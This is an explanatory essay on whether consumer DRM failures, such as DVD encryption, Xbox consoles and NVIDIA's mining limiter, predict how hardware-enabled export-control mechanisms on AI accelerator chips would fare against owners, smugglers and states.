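# Where consumer DRM precedents mislead about governed AI chips

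## Consumer DRM, AI chips and the controls proposed for them

Consumer DRM (digital rights management) is the set of technical locks that sellers build into content or devices to restrict what buyers can do with them. Examples include locks on film discs, game consoles, phones and graphics cards. In recent years, researchers and lawmakers have proposed related locks for the chips that train and run AI systems, to serve public policy. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) that reports on or restricts the chip's use for a policy purpose. The most commonly proposed purpose is enforcing export controls. A governed AI chip is a data-center AI accelerator with one or more HEMs.

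Buyers have defeated many consumer DRM systems, and critics of HEMs expect the same to happen to governed AI chips. How far the comparison holds depends on which DRM systems are being compared and how much of their technology the chips share.

### Two kinds of consumer DRM

Content protection is meant to prevent copying. The seller ships a film encrypted, and only approved players hold the keys to decrypt it. An attacker wants to extract an unencrypted copy from the player. Once one person succeeds, that copy plays on any machine, and the encryption on everyone else's disc protects very little.

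Use restriction locks a machine, such as a console or phone, so that it runs only software its maker has approved. An attacker wants that particular machine to run something else. CNAS, a Washington think tank that favors controls on AI chips, cites the iPhone and some multiplayer games in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*. The iPhone's on-chip mechanisms block unauthorized apps, and the games use a security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Intel On Demand is a related commercial scheme in which customers buy licenses to unlock functions on chips they already have.

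Most HEMs resemble use restriction. An attacker wants a governed AI chip's computing power, which can't be copied and shared as a file. Evidence from film discs therefore applies less directly than evidence from consoles and phones, except in the case of the secret keys inside the chip.

### The parts they share

Nearly all of these locks rely on digital signatures. A manufacturer signs a file with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the manufacturer signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

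The root of trust is the part of a device that does the first check and that nothing else checks. It is usually a small amount of code and a key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon so that later software cannot change them. In secure boot, the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware when the device powers on, and starts that firmware only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on until the whole system is running.

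NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip of the Hopper generation, works this way. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) report in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the chip's permanent boot code, together with a separate controller where the board has one, checks the firmware of a small security processor. The security processor then checks the signed firmware of another processor, which manages the rest of the chip. NVIDIA publishes few details, so the researchers pieced the design together from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer and messages they intercepted between the chip and its driver.

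An owner could reinstall an old version of the firmware and exploit a known flaw in it, because the old version still carries a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the chip that only goes up. Firmware with a number below the counter will not start. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method for licenses, in which the chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it used.

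A device key lets other people verify a chip's identity, whereas signed firmware lets the chip verify that its code came from its maker. The factory burns a unique secret key into each H100's fuses, and only one security engine on the chip can read it. The key identifies the chip reliably only while it stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who read the key could load it onto another machine somewhere else and have that machine answer in the chip's place. In this respect a device key is like the film on a disc, since one successful extraction produces something that anyone can copy.

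Attestation puts the device key to use. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs, which a distant party can check. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The party doing the checking collects a chain of certificates that links the chip's own key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
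2. It requests a report from the chip. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some piece of firmware or configuration, and the chip signs it with a key that it derives from its fused secret and from the firmware it has loaded.
3. It compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of correct values. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

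Attestation by itself does not restrict how a chip is used. An owner who does not want to report can disconnect the chip from the network and keep using it, unless some other mechanism stops the chip from working without the report.

These measures protect against software attacks, and designers have two further tools against someone who opens the device. Tamper evidence means that physical interference leaves marks an inspector can find. It doesn't prevent interference, and it is useful only if someone inspects the device. Tamper response means that interference makes the device erase its keys or disable itself. Some commercial security modules, the hardened boxes in which companies store cryptographic keys, already erase their secrets this way. O'Gara and colleagues note that electronic sensors need power, so a chip might be unguarded in a shipping crate or during an outage. One remedy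 they discuss is an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing irregularities generate the key, so that cutting into the enclosure destroys the key without needing a battery.

The same authors distinguish "tamper-resistant" from "tamper-proof." A tamper-resistant design makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, while a tamper-proof one makes it too expensive for every attacker who matters. The second standard is much harder to meet if those attackers include governments.

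### Accelerators and the controls proposed for them

A data-center AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are descended from graphics processing units (GPUs) but now differ greatly from the cards in gaming computers. An NVIDIA H100 has about 80 billion transistors and draws hundreds of watts. Operators typically mount eight in a server and connect the servers with very fast links, and a leading AI developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train a system. Even so, O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. NVIDIA designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. This concentration is a large part of why policymakers see the chips as a practical place to apply rules.

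One proposed control is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. Another is an operating license, a signed, limited permission without which the chip stops or slows down. CNAS sees a use for such licenses when an owner has acquired chips in violation of export controls or refuses to take part in legally required verification.

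Workload verification means checking what a chip is doing. The simplest version counts computation, so that a regulator can tell whether a training run has crossed a legal threshold. A harder version distinguishes AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The most ambitious would let a developer prove a specific claim, such as that a training run left out a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model or the data. O'Gara and colleagues add controls on how chips connect. A chip might exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others, or only with as many as a regulator allows, which would make it harder to assemble a very large cluster in secret.

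The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of advanced chips, is the nearest thing to a legal mandate in the United States. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. However, the definition is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose which option applies. The bill could therefore become law without adding a new function to any chip.

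The readiness of the bill's technical options is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. In November 2026 lawmakers were negotiating over the bill as part of the annual defense authorization act. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a slate of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

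### What the chips already have

As of late 2026, chips of the H100 class and later have a root of trust, secure boot, a fused device key and attestation. NVIDIA combined these features into a system for confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a chip in somebody else's data center without the operator seeing the customer's data. The operator is therefore the expected attacker. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which that attacker controls the host computer, tries to install altered firmware and can pull the GPU out of its slot. This is close to the "owner as attacker" case in discussions of HEMs, where the party that holds the chip tries to defeat its controls.

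The resemblance ends at the chip's packaging. NVIDIA excludes attackers who open the package and probe the circuits inside from its threat model, because it considers such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That may be good enough for a company renting a GPU for a month, but it is much less reassuring to a government that wants to rely on chips in a rival's possession.

Sources disagree about whether confidential computing can cover several GPUs at once. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that it does not yet do so, but the claim rests on a 2024 source. Documentation from Intel, which runs an attestation service, now lists multi-GPU attestation for both NVIDIA's H100 and its newer B200. Attesting the GPUs in a server is still far short of attesting a training run across tens of thousands of them.

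NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service whose software the customer installs, provides a light form of location verification. Tom's Hardware reported that it estimates a GPU's location from the delay in its replies, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. That is enough to indicate a country. The service was optional at first, but on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require it for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about the size of one leading developer's training cluster.

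The software only reads data, so it reports on the machine without restricting it. According to NVIDIA's description, the service offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips can join, but the service does not collect the signed proof of identity that an H100 can give.

Most of the other proposed controls are still being designed. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." Ansari rated software location checks as near-term, but found that tamper-resistant metering of computation, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licenses all need research and development first. Ansari rated chip-enforced limits on chip-to-chip links as speculative. The H100 has counters for operations and data transfers, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined opponent.

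Physical protection may be the largest gap. Much of the research on it concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, and an enclosure that suits a smart card would trap an accelerator's heat. False alarms are another problem, because even if they were rare on any one chip, they would regularly interrupt a cluster of thousands. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build the missing pieces. It suggested starting with licenses in firmware, then adding tamper evidence, and leaving full tamper-proofing for later generations of chips.

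### Class breaks and per-chip attacks

If somebody defeats one of these mechanisms, the damage depends heavily on whether the second chip is easier to defeat than the first. The security writer Bruce Schneier explained the difference with door locks in *Class Breaks*, a 2017 essay on his site Schneier on Security. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the burglar has to start again at the next door. An electronic hotel lock may have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a card for every door in the building, and if the attacker publishes the method, people with no skill can do the same.

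The hotel lock is an example of a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of a type with almost no further effort. The mechanical lock illustrates a per-chip attack, which must be repeated on each device. The same AI chip can be vulnerable to both. A flaw in the permanent boot code would allow a serious class break, because the manufacturer cannot correct code that is fixed in silicon. Opening a chip's package to disable a meter would be a per-chip attack.

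Besides the cost per chip, the number of chips an attacker must compromise also matters. An operating license forces an attacker to compromise every chip they want to run without one. A limit on cluster size is more fragile. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could connect groups of chips that are supposed to stay separate.

The DRM record includes class breaks and per-chip attacks, content protection and use restriction, and locks that were broken quickly and locks that lasted for years. Counting the broken locks is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to governed AI chips. It is more useful to ask which features of the DRM cases produced their outcomes, and whether those features are present for AI chips.

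## The argument that DRM always gets broken

Critics of controls on AI chips often cite the DRM record as a whole instead of comparing individual cases. Trent (2019) made the general claim in *The Power of Physical Access*, the summary of a conference talk. He wrote that console makers were among the first private companies to take security seriously, but attackers with almost no money defeated their protections because the attackers had the machines in their hands. Such locks have failed, he argued, and "ultimately always will." His main example was the Nintendo Switch. Hobbyists had developed powerful attacks against it less than two years after its launch.

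Applied to AI chips, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attacker holds the device, and can open it, measure it and try again as often as they like with nobody watching.
2. The defender has to close every hole, while the attacker needs only one. The hole may even be outside the device, as in 2022, when hackers stole signing certificates from NVIDIA itself.
3. Once somebody finds a way in, they publish it, and other people copy it at little cost.
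4. Therefore any lock on an AI chip will fail.

A hostile owner does hold the chip, and designers do make mistakes. The argument's weaker assumptions are that a break is always easy to copy and that the lock will fail if somebody gets in. Somebody may get in too late, or on too few chips, to matter. People who accept the second assumption set a very high standard. Rohlf (2024), for example, likens chip controls to DRM and writes that they must be "near perfect" to have long-term value.

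### Why one leaked film is enough

The idea that a single break is enough comes largely from disputes over music and films. Four Microsoft engineers gave a careful version of it at a 2002 workshop on DRM, which LWN reported at the time in *Microsoft examines the Darknet*. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, uses "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied discs and emailed passwords. The paper assumes that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link those users to one another.

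Under these assumptions, a film extracted from one disc can reach everyone who wants it, however well the other discs are encrypted. Biddle and colleagues concluded that every content protection system will leak popular material, because a few experts will defeat it or somebody will copy the material before the studio protects it.

They also asked whether breaking one player helps with breaking the next, and described a system open to class breaks as weak against "break once, break everywhere." For a film, this weakness matters surprisingly little, because one defeated player can unlock everything it can play, and the unlocked files then spread without further attacks.

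A design that forces attackers to repeat their work on each device did little for film studios, but it could provide most of the protection for a governed AI chip. An unlocked chip, unlike an unlocked film, can't be copied, so unlocking the thousandth chip takes about as much work as unlocking the tenth.

However, the method of unlocking is information that people can copy. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that darknets carry hacking tools as readily as songs. The code for decrypting DVDs spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made developing such tools a crime. How much a published method helps the next owner depends on what else they need. If it is a program, they can download it and run it on every chip they have. If it involves opening the chip's package, the instructions save them the research, but they still need the equipment and labor, and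 they still lose the chips they ruin.

Biddle and colleagues limited their claim to "widely distributed" goods, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and set aside military and industrial secrets. They thought goods sold to corporations were less exposed, because corporations mostly try to stay within the law. They also argued that even a system open to a class break could be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Data-center accelerators are sold in bulk to a fairly small number of organizations, so the paper is weak support for a prediction about them. But its point about corporations is no reason to expect less exposure when the buyer is a smuggler or a government.

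The same paper treats tying software to one machine as an easier problem than protecting a film, because the software only has to resist tampering, while a film player must also keep a secret. Yet the paper adds that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by then. Like a film player, a HEM that relies on attestation must keep a secret, namely the device key.

### Anderson's condition

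The security engineer Ross Anderson also uses the word "always" in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020). He writes that "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually" unless some critical code is kept where the user cannot copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on a server. In the early days of personal computers, hobbyists ran protected programs in a debugger, a tool for watching code as it executes, and removed every call to the copy-protection routines.

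His "always" thus applies to software-only locks on a computer the owner fully controls. He cites the lesson as one reason consoles and iPhones run only signed code. A governed AI chip would also run only signed code, and it would have a root of trust in silicon.

Pirates have broken hardware protection too. Anderson describes how satellite television broadcasters in the 1990s kept their keys on smart cards. Pirates reverse-engineered new cards within months and sold clones, and by mid-1995 the main British satellite broadcaster was losing 5% of its revenue to piracy. Broadcasters later built secret algorithms into the cards' circuitry. After that, only a handful of laboratories could still attack the cards.

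### What "broken" can mean

Whether DRM always gets broken depends on what counts as a break. In a laboratory demonstration, a skilled person defeats the lock on one or a few devices, often with special equipment. A public tool lets other people repeat the attack without understanding it. Mass use means that many owners do repeat it. Any of these can happen after the product's commercial life, when the seller has already earned most of the revenue the lock was meant to protect.

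A console maker can largely ignore a demonstrated attack that nobody turns into a tool. A government trying to restrict AI chips has less reason to ignore one, because a single well-funded owner with thousands of chips could turn a published demonstration into a private tool. Developing that tool would still take time, and the effort may not succeed at scale.

### Disc encryption

The encryption on DVDs failed early and thoroughly. According to Anderson, the industry added it at the last minute, after film studios refused to release major films without it. The designers chose a 40-bit key to comply with US export rules, and flaws in the design reduced its effective length to 16 bits. A computer can try all of the roughly 65,000 possible keys almost instantly. Experts knew of the weakness by the time DVDs went on sale in 1996.

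Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, reverse-engineered the DVD encryption scheme and wrote DeCSS, a decryption program that became public in 1999, early in the DVD's commercial life. Industry lawyers won injunctions against people who posted it, but the publicity spread it further. Linux users had a reason other than piracy to want it, because the industry's rules did not allow for an open-source player.

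DVDs nevertheless sold extremely well. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that sales had exceeded the industry's wildest expectations. According to Anderson, Disney was making most of its money from DVDs by 2008. Copying a film was still slow and inconvenient, and enough people preferred to pay.

A policy that aims to limit a rival's total computing power can tolerate leakage, as the DVD business did. Losing control of ten percent of the chips would weaken the policy without defeating it. But the DVD's commercial success is no reassurance if the policy aims to prevent even one unlicensed training run above a certain size.

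### The Xbox One

Microsoft's consoles show that the time it takes to break DRM can vary widely, even when the same company is defending against the same kind of owner. The first Xbox relied on a secret 512-byte program in a chip that NVIDIA made for it. Within three months of launch, the hardware researcher Andrew "bunnie" Huang had extracted the program by recording it as it passed between chips (RET2 Systems, 2023).

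Microsoft designed the Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013, to resist attacks by its owner. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) explained that the design treats everything the processor reads from storage, and even from working memory, as untrusted. He said that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but had not done this to the Xbox One or Sony's PlayStation 4 in almost six years on the market.

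The design also weakens the premise that an attacker needs only one vulnerability. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes separately protected software layers whose keys change between versions, so defeating one version does not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The exception is the boot ROM, the small permanent program that starts the security processor and is the console's root of trust.

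The date of the first public break depends on what counts as a break. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* reports that hobbyists copied game discs and the contents of the console's storage within weeks of the launch. Those copies evidently did not enable piracy, since Chen could not otherwise have made his claim in 2019. Over the following years, hobbyists found several smaller flaws, including one that let players edit their saved games.

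More serious breaks followed in July 2024. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes two public tools. One took control of the part of the system that runs apps, on three versions of the system software. The other used a flaw in a game to copy other games off the console. Microsoft soon patched the first and withdrew the app it depended on. Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that one of that tool's developers said it was not a jailbreak. It gave owners control of the environment that Microsoft's developer mode already opens to them, and did not let them play pirated games. The copying tool defeated part of the content protection, but the restriction on what an ordinary console would run largely survived.

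The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen publicly broke the Xbox One's root of trust in 2026, when he presented an attack on its boot ROM at the RE//verse conference. TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defenses. Gaasedelen had probably succeeded some time before, because an entry in the ConsoleMods history that appears to predate the talk credits "Doom," his nickname, with running code on the boot ROM. The Xbox One therefore lasted about 12 years on the strictest definition of a break, and less than 11 on a looser one.

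Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One makes the processor skip security steps by disturbing its power supply at two exact moments. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the attack requires physical access and custom equipment, some of which Gaasedelen had to develop because the console's internal activity is so hard to observe. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the attack succeeds roughly once in 10,000 attempts, and that finding suitable settings took millions of trial runs. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, but it affects only early versions of the console.

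TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) judged the attack impractical for widespread use. All the early consoles share the flaw, but someone has to do physical work on each one, so the attack is closer to a per-chip attack than to a class break. It also came more than five years after Microsoft had replaced the Xbox One with a newer console. The Xbox One supports the claim that everything gets broken eventually, but a break this late and laborious matters little to a seller.

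### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In 2021, NVIDIA tried to restrict how buyers used its graphics cards. People were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers could not find any. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half, while other work would run normally.

NVIDIA was the first to defeat the limiter, by accident. In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Smith (2021) described the limiter as essentially a software DRM system. In mid-March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA released a test driver that left the limiter out. Owners only had to install it, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Casas reported in *Nvidia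 Confirms The 470.05 Driver That Enabled 50 MH/s ETH Mining* that copies remained online after NVIDIA acknowledged the mistake.

NVIDIA then introduced a revised limiter across most of the product line, and developers of mining software wore it down in stages.

| Date | Event | Share of full Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | about 50% |
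| Mid-March 2021 | NVIDIA's test driver removes the limiter on that card | 100% |
| May 2021 | NVIDIA extends a revised limiter to more cards | about 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining software partly defeats the revised limiter | 70% |
| May 7, 2022 | NiceHash, a mining company, unlocks almost all limited cards | 100% |
| May 19, 2022 | NiceHash largely unlocks the two cards with a third version | 90% |

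The August 2021 figure comes from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) gives the date of the full unlock, and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) covers the last stage. The full unlock was a tool that anyone with an affected card could download. Tom's Hardware tested it on one high-end card, whose mining speed rose from 77 million to about 108 million calculations a second (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*).

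By then the limiter was hardly needed. Card prices were falling, and Tom's Hardware estimated that the high-end card would need almost a year of mining to pay for itself. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. A miner who bought a limited card in late May 2021 and adopted each improvement immediately would have averaged about three-quarters of the card's full speed until the switch. Miners who used the blocked capacity to mine a second currency lost even less.

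The limiter closely resembles some HEMs because it tried to recognize one kind of computation on a general-purpose NVIDIA chip. Its defeat is good evidence against workload checks that depend on drivers and on recognizable patterns in the computation. It is much weaker evidence about device keys or roots of trust, because miners didn't have to extract a key or replace a root of trust to get around the limiter.

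### Which locks people remember

Famous DRM systems are a biased sample. Someone who breaks a system can give a talk or release a tool, and reporters have a story, while a system that keeps working gets much less attention. The Xbox One is unusual because it became famous for remaining unbroken, and even then the number of articles jumped when someone broke it. Anyone who estimates the failure rate from memory will probably overestimate it.

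The record can also make DRM look stronger than it is, because some unbroken locks never faced a serious attack. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and the open-source programmers who worked hard to open the first Xbox left Sony's console alone. Xbox One owners could run their own apps in developer mode, and Microsoft also released many of the console's games for PCs. Outsiders can't tell how much of the Xbox One's 12 years without a break was due to good engineering and how much to weak demand for one.

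Biddle and colleagues noticed this problem in 2002. They wrote that DRM systems typically protected content for "months to years," but that the content was of little interest and was available elsewhere without DRM. The only system protecting valuable content was the DVD's, and it was broken soon after home computers and networks became good enough to share films.

A failed attack proves little unless one knows how hard the attackers tried. Anderson recounts that in the 1990s Intel paid his Cambridge group to spend two weeks attacking a prototype DVD player program. The group got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge could not break it. Johansen later spent a month on the code and succeeded.

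Public records also leave out attackers who keep quiet. Hobbyists gain a reputation by publishing their attacks, but an owner running AI chips in violation of export controls has a strong reason to keep a working attack secret. A break may therefore have happened earlier than its publicly known date.

Together, these biases make an average of past DRM systems nearly useless for forecasting. Advanced AI chips are expensive and in demand, so the best guide to attackers' motivation is past cases in which they stood to make a lot of money. Satellite television pirates, for example, needed months to break their targets, but those were cheap smart cards from the 1990s. A modern accelerator should be considerably harder to attack.

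### How much delay an AI chip needs

A lock that eventually fails can still be useful if it holds while the chip is most valuable. Suppose an accelerator stays in service for six years and its value for training AI systems halves every two years as better chips appear. A lock that holds for one year after installation then covers about a third of the chip's lifetime value. Two years cover 57%, three years 74% and four years 86%. These assumptions are illustrative, but for any chip that loses value quickly, the first year of protection covers more value than the fifth.

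The first Xbox's secret lasted three months, which would cover about 10% of the value of such a chip, while the Xbox One's protection lasted 12 years, which would cover all of it. Because DRM has lasted for such different lengths of time, the claim that "DRM always gets broken" is not enough to determine whether a lock on an AI chip would last long enough.

A class break is worse than these percentages show, because attackers can start work when the first chips ship, while customers keep buying the same model. If sales continue steadily for two years and a class break comes three years after launch, the earliest chips are protected for three years and the last ones for only one. This lowers the average share of value covered from 74% to 56%. With a per-chip attack, protection doesn't end for every chip at once, because each chip stays locked until someone attacks it.

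How much delay is enough also depends on the purpose. A government that wants to keep a rival's computing power behind its own gains something from every year of delay. Preventing anyone from building a particular kind of AI system is harder. A large training run takes months and produces a file that can be copied as easily as a film. An owner who unlocks enough aging chips needs to finish only one run, so breaking the restrictions in a chip's fourth year could still matter. By then, though, developers with newer chips may have built much stronger systems.

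Delay is most useful when the defender learns of the break. The manufacturer can then correct the next design and confine the damage to chips already sold. If the attacker keeps the break secret, the manufacturer may build the same flaw into its next generation, and the government will keep relying on locks that no longer work.

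## Two opposite readings of how AI chips differ

Governed AI chips differ from consoles and graphics cards in who owns them, where they sit, how many an owner needs and who might attack them. Supporters and critics of HEMs largely agree on these differences. Supporters think they remove much of what made consumer DRM weak, while critics think they expose the same kind of lock to much stronger attackers.

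Both sides cite the iPhone. In their January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers use it as an example of a working lock like the ones they propose. Three months later, the security researcher Chris Rohlf agreed in a reply essay that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards its keys, had largely held up in recent years. This did not reassure him, because he expected anyone trying to defeat export controls to spend far more than anyone had spent on unlocking iPhones.

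### The case that AI chips are easier to protect

Supporters compare governed chips with today's weak controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) points out that US officials have no reliable way to learn who holds an AI chip after export. Exporters check buyers against a list of banned organizations, but a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A lock that only some owners could defeat would be an improvement on this. Accordingly, the paper aims only to help "detect and deter" smuggling.

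The supply chain also favors the defender. A small number of allied countries make everything that goes into the most advanced AI chips, so few governments would have to agree before every new chip carried the same mechanism. Chip buyers may also benefit, whereas a film buyer gets nothing from the encryption on a disc. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to promise easier export terms for chips with specified security features, which could let some customers buy chips they otherwise couldn't.

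A government might even want the mechanism in its own chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would let states prove they were keeping their promises about their computing. A state that broke the enclosure could no longer prove this.

The January report distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and does not claim that one level of protection suits every owner. Roughly, owners in the first context have little reason to interfere with a chip, owners in the second would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, and owners in the third do not care whether anyone notices. CNAS counts anyone who tries to get around a mechanism as an adversary, including an ordinary company avoiding a regulation.

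Most console owners who modify their machines belong in the third group. If the maker notices, it can do little beyond banning the console from its online services. A cloud company that wants to keep buying NVIDIA's chips has much more to lose, so a lock too weak for consoles might be adequate for the chips it buys.

CNAS's three stages, from firmware licenses through tamper evidence to tamper-proofing, follow from these contexts. CNAS recommends the firmware license only as an extra precaution for exports that are going ahead anyway to places with a high smuggling risk. Tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, and full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for inspections.

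The Commerce Department would allow exports to riskier places as the chips' security features improved. Meanwhile, the government would pay outsiders to attack those features, beginning with a public prize for finding flaws in the chips already on sale.

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes the first stage in detail. He estimated that existing chips could support licenses within a year if they had firmware verification, rollback protection and secure permanent memory, all of which the H100 appears to have. He acknowledged that such a system would be open to physical attack until the hardware changed.

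The second and third stages account for most of CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years, which runs from when leading chip firms begin serious engineering work. In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had yet fabricated the two most developed designs for metering computation on a chip, or tested them against physical attack. Ansari adds the four years that Aarne and colleagues allow for the new chips to become widespread. If the engineering work began in 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

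The slow end of that range could be too late. HEMs are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and training a leading AI system requires a large cluster. Ansari estimates that these conditions will erode by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic case.

Ansari makes the supporters' security argument more precisely than CNAS does by dividing attackers into three tiers according to what each can realistically do.

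Commercial actors want to avoid license fees or reporting rules. They mostly attack the logic of a mechanism by altering firmware, disguising one kind of computation as another, or looking for mistakes in how the chip checks licenses. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop much of this.

Well-resourced groups outside government can also attack the hardware in places where they face no legal action. They can buy equipment to infer a secret key from a chip's power use or to disturb the chip's voltage as it checks a license. Ansari expects them to do this to selected chips rather than on an industrial scale.

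Nation-states have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie later proposed, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), putting thousands of separate locks in each chip, which would make the work even slower. Ansari worries more that a state would insert a back door during design or manufacturing, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

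Ansari concludes that imperfect protection can be enough. For the first two tiers, defeating the lock must cost more than complying with it. An attack by a state must leave evidence that somebody can find later by inspecting the site, cutting open sample chips or spotting discrepancies in a chip registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material.

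The nuclear comparison has limits, some of which Ansari lists. Border guards can detect radioactive material, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. The IAEA also works with the consent of the countries it inspects, so its methods would work much better on a government that had signed an agreement than on a smuggler's customer, who would never let an inspector in.

### The case that AI chips are harder to protect

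Rohlf likens HEMs to DRM but expects them to face a much more dangerous attacker. A state-level attacker will probably extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and disguising the code will not prevent this. It may also try to steal the source code from the manufacturer or break into the computers of the engineers who wrote it. If it can get many chips to practice on, it can usually carry out physical attacks too. Rohlf therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker will find and use any flaw.

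Fixing the flaw afterward is also harder than on a phone, because the chip's owner does not want the fix. CNAS proposes a security module that would prevent the chip from running without current firmware, so the owner would have to install the fix or lose the use of the chip. This works only if the flaw does not let the owner bypass the module itself.

Rohlf and Ansari are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rohlf writes that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. He fears a class break, such as one that exploits a programming error present in every chip, but could tolerate some per-chip attacks, such as extracting each chip's key with custom hardware. Ansari's claim that attacks do not scale applies to physical attacks on individual chips, not to attacks that exploit a shared programming error. They disagree mainly about whether manufacturers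 can ship complicated security firmware without such an error. Ansari's own account of Intel's SGX, a system for isolating sensitive programs, gives Rohlf some support, since researchers broke it repeatedly.

Rohlf also raises a problem that console makers seldom face. A game made for one console generally has to be played on that console, but any sufficiently fast chip can provide computing power, including older chips without a HEM and chips from another country's factories. Rohlf argues that there is no protection at all unless every capable chip carries a mechanism. That goes too far if the alternatives are scarce or much slower, but even an unbreakable mechanism on new American chips could have little effect.

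Some of the most useful cautions come from researchers who want HEMs to work. In a 2024 study of HEMs, researchers at RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, warned that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack," as Ansari reports. They also called for more research into keeping HEMs secure in an adversary's possession. O'Gara and colleagues think HEMs need unusually reliable protection against tampering, because an owner who secretly evaded one could gain a large economic or military advantage.

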